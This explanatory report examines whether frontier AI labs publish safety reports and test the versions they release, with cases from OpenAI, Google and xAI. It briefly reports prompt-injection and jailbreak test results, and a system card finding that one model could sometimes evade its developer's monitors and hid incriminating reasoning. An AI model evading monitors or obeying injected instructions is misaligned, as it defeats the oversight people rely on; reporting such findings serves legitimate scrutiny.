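# Safety failures at the release of frontier AI models, and what they do to trust in the labs

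## What is a lab supposed to do before it releases a frontier model?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI build them. The abilities that make such a model useful to a biologist or a security engineer could also help someone make a weapon or break into a hospital's network. Since 2023 the companies have promised to test their most capable models for dangerous abilities before release, put matching protections in place and publish the results. No law required these promises when the companies made them. Their wording varies a good deal between documents, so checking whether a company kept its word at a particular launch has to start with what that company promised.

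### Safety frameworks and thresholds

Companies set out their rules in a safety framework, a public document that lists the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research institute for AI governance. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the non-profit that first proposed such policies, shows that all twelve include safeguards for deployment, but only nine include conditions for halting a deployment. All twelve also include a procedure for revising the policy, so each company can change its own commitments.

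Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company's own rules require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches High in the first area when it can give novices (people with only a basic technical background in the field) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same person could do with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021.

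Once a model reaches that level, OpenAI must have strong security controls around it and, before any external deployment, safeguards against misuse that meet OpenAI's High standard. It might train the model to refuse dangerous requests and to withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a refusal. It might also monitor use closely enough to stop an attacker in time, or give access only to people it trusts. At the Critical level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

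Some companies use numbers instead. Under the framework that xAI (2025) published in December 2025, a model can be deployed only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry and has a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. A number leaves less room for argument than a judgement about what novices could do. But the biology question set is internal to xAI, and the answer rate measures how often the model refuses, not how much it could help someone if the refusals failed.

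### From the last tests to the launch

OpenAI's framework starts with testing the model the company means to deploy, or something close to it. OpenAI runs each model the framework covers through automated tests, and for each test it sets in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. Testers try to draw out as much as a determined attacker could, using the highest settings, a variant that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task). OpenAI still regards a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after launch. If the scores leave doubt, OpenAI can order slower work: expert red-teaming (specialists trying to make the model do harm), laboratory studies, or tests by an outside body.

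Staff then compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. The group makes what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment", weighing both the results and how far it trusts the tests.

If a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI's staff work out how the harm could come about in this particular deployment, match each route with a safeguard, and measure how well the safeguard works. They put this in a Safeguards Report, with an estimate of the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards too weak and propose others. But OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, overseen by a committee of the board, and no outside body has a veto. OpenAI brings in external evaluators if it judges that a deployment warrants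 them, and then only "when available and feasible". Anthropic's rules provide for a little more outside scrutiny. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of the company's board, the authority to request external review of its Risk Reports and to approve the choice of reviewers.

Publication and release come next, often through a staged release, in which selected users get the model before the public does. Monitoring continues after release. OpenAI has committed to reviewing its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected.

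OpenAI publicly described most of these steps as it prepared GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), published two days before the launch, announced that the model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks to strengthen its protections. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI at first limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and it promised fuller results in the system card at launch. All of this is OpenAI's own account, and OpenAI itself judged that the remaining risk was low enough,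 even though it wanted to launch the model.

### What a system card contains

A system card is a developer's published report on one model's tests, risks and safeguards. Some companies call it a model card or a safety report. It records what the company did with that model, while the framework applies to every model until the company revises it.

OpenAI's framework requires it to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each of the three areas, and its reasons for deploying the model. If the model is beyond the High threshold, OpenAI must also publish information about the safeguards. It may summarise or redact any of this to protect safety or intellectual property.

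System cards now cover much more than that minimum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with the threshold finding, then covers training data, use inside the company, responses to harmful requests, protections for teenagers, and resistance to jailbreaks. It also covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The model's success rate against indirect attacks of this kind rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. OpenAI reported unfavorable results too, including that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try. The card also describes test conditions that affect how the scores should be read. For example, OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests without the filters that protect the model in ordinary use.

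A card can also change after launch. OpenAI published Astra's card on September 3, 2026 and had added six entries to its change log by the end of the month. One corrected health scores that came from a misconfigured test, and another added an appendix on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A card published on release day may therefore be incomplete or wrong in places.

### What the companies promised, and when

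Labs first made promises to a government in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. xAI did not sign. The sixth commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the one relevant to system cards, is to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases" that the commitments cover. Each report is meant to describe the company's safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on society, and the results of adversarial testing.

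The commitment has no deadline, though the preamble comes closer to setting one. It describes a duty to make products safe "before introducing them to the public", and it counts making test results public as part of that duty. Read strictly, this could mean that the report must be out before the model is. A company could answer that the operative sentence only promises reports "for" releases, without giving a date. The text doesn't settle the question, but the stricter reading seems closer to the purpose, since a report published after millions of people have started using a model can't inform their decision to start.

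The White House also created no way to check whether companies kept their commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the sixteen signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI came first with 83%. Most of the commitments did not require companies to disclose what they had done, so a zero could mean that a company had done nothing or only that it had published nothing. The seven indicators on public reporting also ignored timing, so a company could earn full marks on them with a report that came out long after the model.

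The White House text also didn't specify when a company should hold a model back, as GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* noted. The next agreement partly filled this gap. On May 21, 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, this time including xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Under the text archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), signatories will assess a model's risks "before deploying that model or system". They will set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds. If they can't, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The deadline for publishing their frameworks was the next summit in the series, held in Paris in February 2025. In an update for that summit, OpenAI (2025) said it remained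 committed to its earlier promises.

The Seoul commitments, though, were no firmer than the Washington ones about reports on individual models. Companies promised "public transparency" on how they carried out the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. So they have to assess a model before deploying it, but the commitments set no deadline for publishing the assessment.

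Individual companies have made the clearest promises on timing. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI promised to "continue to publish our Preparedness findings with each frontier model release", wording that is hard to read as allowing publication some weeks later. xAI wrote only that it "may publish" certain kinds of information, including benchmark results that it would share "with relevant audiences" at major releases.

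Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has made some of these promises legally binding by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The European Union's Code of Practice does something similar under the AI Act, with a chapter on assessing, reducing and reporting serious risks. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* summarises that chapter.

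### What the wording leaves open

Three words carry most of the weight in these texts, and none has a settled meaning.

The commitments define "frontier" differently. The White House commitments of July 2023 covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company that released its best model yet and matched the industry leader would not have to report on it. Wang and colleagues point out that when the second group of companies signed that September, the White House changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model. The Seoul definition is wider still and covers models that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced ones. A cheaper, slightly weaker version of a flagship model would fall outside both White House definitions but might fall under the Seoul one.

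"New" is also hard to define, because companies update their models constantly. OpenAI applies its framework to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risks. This includes incremental updates that bring an unexpectedly large jump in ability. A model derived from one that OpenAI has already found to be below High will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. This is reasonable, since not every minor fix needs a full review. But in doubtful cases, OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework applies.

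"Release" can also refer to more than one moment. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get Astra first and paying ChatGPT customers would get it "in the coming days". The system card appeared on the day of the announcement, before that wider access. If it had appeared only with the wider access, OpenAI and a critic could have disagreed about whether it was late. A company may also use a model internally well before any customer sees it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) has a separate stage for internal deployment, with its own alignment tests and monitoring.

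### Release-day gaps

A release-day gap is something that a company's own rules or promises call for and that is absent when users first get the model. Under a staged release, the clock starts with the first outside users. The gaps come in five kinds:

- The company publishes no report. One may follow days or months later, or not at all.
- The report covers a different version of the model from the one people can use, for example because the company went on training after the tests.
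- The report exists but lacks an assessment that the framework requires, such as a finding on one of the dangerous abilities the company has undertaken to test for.
- A safeguard that the framework requires is not in operation. This kind has the most direct connection with harm, and outsiders may have trouble seeing it, because companies can summarise or redact what they disclose about safeguards.
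- The company changes the rule shortly before launch, so that nothing is missing under the new wording. The Seoul signatories kept the right to change their approach, but they promised to do so through public updates that include their reasons. A silent change breaks that promise even if the new rule is a good one.

Measuring each company against its own promises is harder on companies that promise more. A system card that arrives three weeks late breaks the promise OpenAI made in April 2025, but the same delay at xAI would not break one, because the key phrase in xAI's framework is "may publish". Simply counting the gaps between promises and practice would therefore make the company with the weakest rules look better than it should.

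## How often do models ship before their safety reports?

OpenAI, Google and xAI have each given outside users a new model before publishing its system card. Where both dates are known, the delay ranged from six days to just over three weeks. In one case, OpenAI decided no report was due. Other models, including some of OpenAI's most capable, launched with a card on the same day.

In the table, the delay runs from the day the first outside users got the model to the date on the report.

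| Model | First access | Report | Delay in days | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | February 2, 2025 | February 25, 2025 | 23 | Limited release; card to come with wider access |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025; dangerous-ability results May 9 | 22; 45 | "Experimental" release; report "forthcoming" |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | None planned | No report | "Not a frontier model" |
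| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | April 16, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 0 | None needed |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | August 2025 | At least 15 | None; xAI did not answer questions |
| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | July 17, 2025 | July 17, 2025 | 0 | None needed |
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | July 8, 2026 | July 14, 2026; revised July 20 | 6 | None reported |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 3, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | 0 | None needed |

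These rows can't show how often models ship before their safety reports. The late cases are included because journalists and critics noticed them, and the three punctual ones are only examples, all from OpenAI. Calculating a rate would require data on every frontier release in the period, and the scoring by Wang and colleagues ignored timing. Some evidence suggests that people already expected cards to be published promptly in early 2025. When Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* contrasted the company with Anthropic, OpenAI and "even Meta".

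A model card published promptly can still be poor. According to Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as the one Google eventually produced for Gemini, and safety researchers criticised both.

### Deep Research and the Pro tier

Deep Research is a ChatGPT tool that searches the web and writes a long report with references. OpenAI launched it on February 2, 2025, for subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan, and *Introducing deep research* (2025) said Plus and Team users would get it next. The tool ran on an early version of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had not yet released in any other form, and OpenAI had published no system card for either.

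Mowshowitz (2025), in *We're in Deep Research*, asked OpenAI why it had released the model before publishing its safety report. OpenAI replied that it had already tested the model under its Preparedness Framework and rated it Medium risk, which was low enough for release under the rules of the time. It said it would publish the report "when we widen access to Plus users". Mowshowitz took OpenAI's position to be that it must test a model before any release, however small, but owes the public a report only when Plus subscribers, free users or outside developers get access.

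OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) is dated February 25. Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, started getting the tool that same day, according to Willison's *Deep research System Card* (2025).

Charging $200 for a subscription limits the number of users, and with it the number of accidents, but it does much less to keep out someone who means harm. Mowshowitz pointed out that anyone could pay it, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, objected that gradual release doesn't mean "anything goes as long as it's 200/month". The White House commitment covers "public releases", which seems to include a product that any member of the public can buy. OpenAI deserves some credit for announcing in advance when the card would come.

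For those 23 days, starting February 2, Pro users lacked information that would have helped them decide whether to give the tool private files. The tool reads unvetted web pages, which exposes it to prompt injection. In one set of tests with images, such attacks changed the model's answer in 18.5% of attempts before OpenAI's fixes and in 2.6% after them. OpenAI expected some real attacks to be more advanced than those in its test set.

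### Gemini 2.5 Pro, the "experimental" release

Google's case lasted longer and involved more explanations. On March 25, 2025, *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025) introduced Gemini 2.5 Pro as both "our most intelligent AI model" and an "experimental version". The model debuted at the top of LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between models' answers. At launch, only paying subscribers could use it in the Gemini app. Four days later, according to 9to5Google, Google opened it to all free users, still labeled experimental.

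Google released the Gemini model without a model card. Tulsee Doshi, who leads product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch this was because the release was experimental, according to All Global News' *Gemini AI Release vs. Safety Reports*. Google used such releases to gather feedback and planned to publish a card when the model became generally available. On April 2 a spokesperson told Fortune that a report was "forthcoming", but a week later Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, found that the report still hadn't been published.

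Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on April 16. Most of its numbers are benchmark scores, shown beside those of five rival models. The safety results take up one small table of automated tests, which compares the model with the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of policy violations in text, for example, was 3.6 percentage points lower. Google said the main safety limitations were over-refusal and a tone that could sound "preachy" when the model declined a request.

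Google also listed tests for dangerous abilities under its Frontier Safety Framework, but gave no results and promised a separate report "coming soon". It published no findings from red-teaming and named no outside testers. Google reported in the card that Gemini beat its rivals at mathematics, but not whether it could help with a cyberattack. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the document "meager". Google told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate".

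Google published the missing results on May 9, 45 days after launch, in an updated model card. Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of Google's capability thresholds, but it had passed the alert threshold for significantly assisting high-impact cyberattacks. Google sets each alert threshold well below the matching capability threshold, as an early warning. It thought a revised model might reach the full threshold within a few months, and it was speeding up its protections and planning more frequent tests. On a new set of hacking challenges, the model released in March solved 11 of 28 at medium difficulty and 4 of 12 hard ones.

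A longer report followed in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". As Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, reported, they asked Google for three things:

- to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible
- to publish evaluation reports on a set timeline
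- to name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, with the dates of their testing.

Google answered that it was meeting its public commitments, and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5.

The lawmakers had a weak case on timing, because the Seoul commitments they relied on set no deadline. They had a better case on outside testing. Signatories had promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing risk. In April, Google did not answer when Fortune asked whether British or American government evaluators had seen the model. In the May card, Google mentioned external testers for biological and chemical risks but reported only its own results.

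The White House commitments would have supported a stronger complaint about the content of Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The commitments applied because Google's launch post placed the model beyond the industry frontier, and the card included none of the adversarial test results they call for.

The "experimental" label described how finished Google considered the product, not how many people could use it or what they could do with it. Gathering early feedback from a few hundred testers might justify holding back a report, but Google had opened the model to everyone with the free app within a week. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA*, acknowledged the label and still called this "a rather widespread release". Google then published both the April card and the May results while the model was still in preview, so preview status can't have prevented it from publishing a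 card.

### GPT-4.1 and "not a frontier model"

OpenAI gave a different reason for publishing no safety report on GPT-4.1. It told reporters in April 2025 that the model was "not a frontier model", because the company's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks.

The comparison is accurate. Google's May card lists scores for both models, taken from OpenAI and public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, o3 scored 69.1% and GPT-4.1 scored 54.6%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, o3 scored 20.3% and GPT-4.1 scored 5.4%. So OpenAI did not break its promise to the White House by leaving GPT-4.1 out, and its own promise on timing also applied only to frontier models.

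It is less clear whether the exemption makes sense for safety. OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an older model whose safety evaluation had found some risks below the level that would block release. As Kahn and Nolan noted, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 had passed that level. A model's rank among its maker's models is weak evidence of what it could help someone do, or how easily a user could talk it out of a refusal. The exemption also gets easier to meet over time, because each new flagship makes every weaker model "not frontier", even one that would have led the industry a year earlier.

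Writing a full card for every minor model would take a lot of work and add little information, so some exemption is reasonable. But when OpenAI relies on an existing report, as its framework allows, a page naming that report and the tests that showed it still applied would be enough.

Google may also have released Gemini 3.5 before its full safety report. The company was using Gemini 3.5 models across its products by its developer conference in May 2026, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind's Tulsee Doshi says AI's next phase depends on user trust* (2026). A full safety report had probably not appeared by the end of July. On July 29, the safety reports section of Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page featured Gemini 3 Pro, the previous generation, and showed no report on 3.5. This is thin evidence, and it doesn't rule out a shorter model card, where Google also summarizes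 its results.

There may be an innocent explanation. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) reported that Google was releasing its small Flash models quickly while its latest flagship Pro model was repeatedly delayed. For the 2.5 series, Google had promised one detailed technical report per model family, due after general availability. If that is still its policy, a family whose small models come out first could be in wide use for months before its report. The small models aren't obviously minor, though. When Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash in September, it said the model matched rivals' larger models on some benchmarks.

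### Grok 4 and Grok 4.5

xAI offered no explanation for Grok 4, its flagship of July 2025. It didn't reply when Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked whether a system card existed or would ever appear. Nolan's article came out on July 17, with the model already in use, and xAI published a card in August, so the delay was at least 15 days. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, a competitor, called the omission "reckless". xAI had promised less than the others, however, having signed the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones.

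Grok 4's test scores would have been useful sooner. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) later included some of them for comparison. Grok 4 scored 55% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments, against a human baseline of 22%. That card may also have been late, since xAI dated it April 7, 2026 and wrote in it that Grok 4.20 was already available in its consumer apps.

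By the summer of 2026, xAI was part of SpaceX and operated as SpaceXAI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) both report that its next model, Grok 4.5, launched on July 8, and *Model Drop* adds that it was available through the coding tool Cursor and SpaceXAI's own developer interface. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, treats the Cursor release as early access and July 9 as the public launch. She found no model card or safety results. OpenAI also opened GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, after an earlier stage of access, and had published a detailed system card for it.

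Six days after the first users got Grok 4.5, a card arrived. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) has 22 pages, about a third of them on safety, and SpaceXAI described its main purpose as informing people "where this model is most useful". It contains a good deal more than Google's first Gemini card:

- Under attack from a range of jailbreaks, the model complied with 0.73% of requests it should have refused.
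- With all safeguards on, it correctly refused 97.9% of dangerous questions on biology and 96.7% on chemistry.
- It complied with 7.8% of harmful requests in an internal hacking test.
- With its safeguards off, it reproduced 80.4% of known software flaws in CyberGym, a test of offensive skill.

SpaceXAI also reported results on child safety, self-harm, honesty and political bias. But it named no outside safety testers, and it left out an alignment audit like the one xAI had run on Grok 4.20, which checked for things like sabotage. It called the model's biological and chemical knowledge "sub-threshold" without saying where the threshold was. It also didn't mention that the virology score had risen from 54% for Grok 4.20 to 65.5%.

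SpaceXAI's revised card of July 20 adds six pages, mostly on capabilities such as circuit design and 3D modelling. Grok 4.5's safety scores didn't change, but two corrections to the CyberGym comparison affect how to read them. The first version listed Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at 0.0% because the model refused every task, which made Grok look far ahead. The revised card replaces that figure with the 78.1% Anthropic measured without safeguards, and adds two models that scored higher than Grok.

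The other correction concerns multiple-choice tests of hazardous biology and chemistry. SpaceXAI first wrote that it ran these tests with the release safeguards on. It later wrote that it ran everything in the biology and chemistry section without safeguards unless stated otherwise. The scores, 90.9% and 87.3%, stayed the same. A test with safeguards on could understate what the model knows, and therefore how dangerous it is.

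The revision also seems to have introduced a mistake. It lowered Grok 4.5's score on a web-research test from 85.3% to 38.4% and Opus 4.8's from 84.8% to 40.7%. The new figures match those for an unrelated database test a page earlier. Each version therefore appears to contain errors that would mislead a reader who relied on it alone.

### Were the models tested before release?

A company may have tested a model even if it hasn't published a safety report. In most of these cases, a spokesperson or someone close to the company said that tests had taken place. But "tested" can mean anything from a routine check that the model refuses harmful requests to a full assessment of its dangerous abilities.

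OpenAI makes the clearest claim of testing before release in its Deep Research card, which describes tests throughout training and a final round before launch. OpenAI did more human probing and automated testing between the Pro launch on February 2 and the wider release, so the February 25 card may describe a better-tested product than the one Pro users first got. There is no comparable account for GPT-4.1.

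Google's statements are harder to reconcile. The spokesperson who promised a report in April 2025 mentioned development tests and "assurance evaluations", the standard safety checks carried out by staff outside the model team, but not Frontier Safety Framework tests, which check for dangerous abilities. In the April card, Google listed these tests among activities "held prior to release". In May it dropped that phrase and explained that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a dangerous level. It then gave the results for 2.5 without saying when it had obtained them.

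This is a coherent way to run a testing programme. If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that models built before the next scheduled tests will stay below the full threshold. The assumption held for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But this approach allows a company to release a model before finishing that model's dangerous-ability tests, and Bankston suspected in April that Google had done this. He also suggested that Google might have finished the tests but adopted a policy of withholding the results until all its users had the model. The published documents are compatible with both explanations.

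Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI later published scores, which confirm that it tested the model at some point. For Grok 4.5, SpaceXAI said its results came from the final deployed version unless otherwise noted, which is good practice, but it didn't say whether it had those results before July 8.

The remaining defence, that the tests were finished and only the writing was late, has some merit because staff have to remove details that would help an attacker, and a rushed card may need correcting, as SpaceXAI's did. But if the results informed the decision to release, somebody must already have summarised them for the people who decided. OpenAI's rules require a written Capabilities Report at that stage. Publishing the main findings on launch day, with the full card to follow, should therefore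 take hours rather than weeks. Adding the date each test finished would take even less time and would let outsiders see whether testing was complete before release.

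## Does the safety report cover the version people can use?

A system card published on launch day can still leave out the most capable version on sale. Companies usually write cards about the underlying model rather than the product customers use. The same model can answer quickly or slowly, work with or without a web browser, and make one or many attempts at a problem. OpenAI sells its most intensive setting as "Pro", and Google calls its own "Deep Think". If a company regards such a mode as a setting rather than a new model, it may not publish safety results for that mode.

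Outsiders can easily overlook whether a safety report covers the version people can use. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, compared the labs' tests for dangerous abilities and noted that OpenAI had run its final biological tests of GPT-5 on the version it released. But a model's settings can change even when its version stays the same.

### How extra computation raises a model's abilities

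Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. With more computation, they can take more steps, notice mistakes and start again. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 did better at hacking as its token limit rose (tokens are fragments of words). This held up to the highest limits the institute tried, which were 50 million tokens per attempt on single tasks and 100 million on simulated networks.

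A Pro mode also makes several attempts in parallel. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds one time in ten would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Real gains are smaller because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same problems. On the institute's expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% with one attempt and 90.5% with five, where the formula would give more than 99%.

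The extra attempts help only if someone or something can pick out the right answer. This is easy for a cyberattack, because the attacker can see whether the break-in worked. It is much harder for a laboratory protocol, so the gain there depends on how well the mode selects the best of its own attempts.

Tools can raise scores too. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 42.7% without tools and 58.7% with them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, according to figures collected in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (Mahajan and a co-author, 2026).

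A lab can do all of this without renaming the model. The refusals trained into a model and the filters around it normally carry over to the stronger mode, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more danger. The main worry is that a model could test just below a capability threshold at its ordinary setting and above it at a higher one.

Companies often use tests of one version to judge another, which is reasonable when the untested version is weaker. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, for example, relies on tests of Gemini 3 Pro because Flash is less capable. With a Pro mode, however, a company tests the weaker version and releases the stronger one as well.

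### GPT-5.4 Pro

On March 5, 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.4 in two versions, Thinking and Pro. Pro was available on the Pro and Enterprise plans and had its own name in the developer interface, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) came out the same day and doesn't mention Pro.

Mahajan and a co-author argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world for several risky kinds of work, including biological research and cyberattacks. They compared its published scores with those of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Pro led clearly on web research and abstract puzzles, and trailed Gemini slightly on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. This evidence is indirect, because none of the five benchmarks tests hacking or weapons knowledge. The comparison also leaves out GPT-5.4 Thinking,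 the version OpenAI had tested, so it doesn't measure how far Pro exceeded that version.

More direct evidence came by accident when the two were evaluating another model. They spent $6,000 running LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. Without tools, Pro scored 78.3% on questions about scientific figures, about the same as Opus 4.6 with tools. OpenAI had released Pro on December 11, 2025, also without a system card. The two guessed that Pro had been the best model for at least two months at dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. But they gave no matching score for GPT-5.2 Thinking, and reading figures correctly is a very different skill from growing a pathogen.

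They first presented the missing system card as a recent problem. After a reader pointed them to OpenAI's earlier statements, they added a prominent correction, in which they said that the pattern went back to at least o3-pro, that others had noticed it before, and that Pro was probably the Thinking model with extra machinery. They kept their recommendations, arguing that a dangerous user has access to the whole system and not just the model inside it. They also thought it "highly unlikely" that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's filters applied to it as well.

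OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered them, but it had explained its position the previous summer in the *GPT-5 System Card*, which described the Pro version as the same model "using a setting that makes use of parallel test time compute". OpenAI considered the ordinary model's safety results a good guide to Pro's and didn't repeat most of the tests. It made an exception for biology, because GPT-5 was near the High threshold there and the extra computation could raise its scores.

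This position is easier to defend for GPT-5.4 than the critics' title suggests. OpenAI already treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High in biology and cybersecurity, and had put the matching safeguards in place. Tests of Pro would have changed its classification only if Pro had reached Critical in one of those areas or High in AI research. OpenAI saw no plausible chance of the Thinking model reaching High in AI research.

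OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't clearly require a new assessment either, because it exempts risks that an existing Safeguards Report addresses. But it does call for testing at the highest settings, and a mode that OpenAI sells to the public seems an obvious one to try. So OpenAI probably didn't have to publish a second card, but it should have put some Pro results in the first one or explained why it had none. Miles Brundage similarly argued that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment of o3-pro because the results would be much the same, it should say so.

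OpenAI repeated its usual warning in the GPT-5.4 card that test results are a lower bound, but a reader can't tell from that how much more Pro could do. The company disclosed much more in the card about GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest model in the family, than about Pro, the most capable product. When it launched mini on March 17, it added an appendix with scores in all three areas and a long argument for why mini was below High. OpenAI had a practical reason to do this, because the finding moved mini into a lower risk category than GPT-5.4 Thinking.

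### Did OpenAI begin testing Pro separately?

The GPT-5.5 card, published on April 23, seven weeks after the GPT-5.4 launch, explicitly covers Pro. OpenAI still treated the ordinary model's results as "strong proxies" for Pro, but it tested Pro separately where it judged that the setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed. This was closer to a return to its approach with GPT-5 than to a new policy.

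The separate tests are worth running because Pro can score well above GPT-5.5. On a set of biochemistry questions, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 30.97%, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32% and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.26%. The gain from GPT-5.5 to Pro was about five times the gain from GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.5. OpenAI had decided beforehand that a jump of 30% between models would call for further investigation. It measured the jump in percentage points, so Pro's gain of 8.29 points over GPT-5.4 Thinking was far below the threshold. As a proportion of the older model's score, however, the gain is 27%, which is close to the threshold.

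Another test covers tacit knowledge for each stage of making a biological weapon, meaning the practical know-how that people usually pick up in a laboratory. Experts set a baseline of 80%. GPT-5.5 fell short of it when OpenAI left out refusals, while Pro scored 81.67%. OpenAI mentioned Pro's score in a sentence under the chart but didn't plot it. Passing the baseline had no consequences because OpenAI already treated the model as High. But for a model near the threshold, the choice of setting could decide whether its score is above or below it.

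In cybersecurity, OpenAI ran Pro on a test of breaking into web applications, where it did slightly better than earlier models. OpenAI skipped a set of hacking puzzles because GPT-5.5 had already exhausted them. To rule out the Critical level, OpenAI let GPT-5.5 search for flaws in widely used software for days, with many lines of work in parallel. The most important cyber finding therefore took extra computation into account, though it didn't come from testing Pro itself. There are no separate Pro results for jailbreaks, prompt injection, deception or AI research.

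Even for ordinary GPT-5.5, outsiders hadn't tested exactly what users got. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, examined two pre-release versions that differed slightly from the final one, and planned to repeat its tests. The UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version. OpenAI disclosed both gaps in the card.

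### Gemini 3 Deep Think

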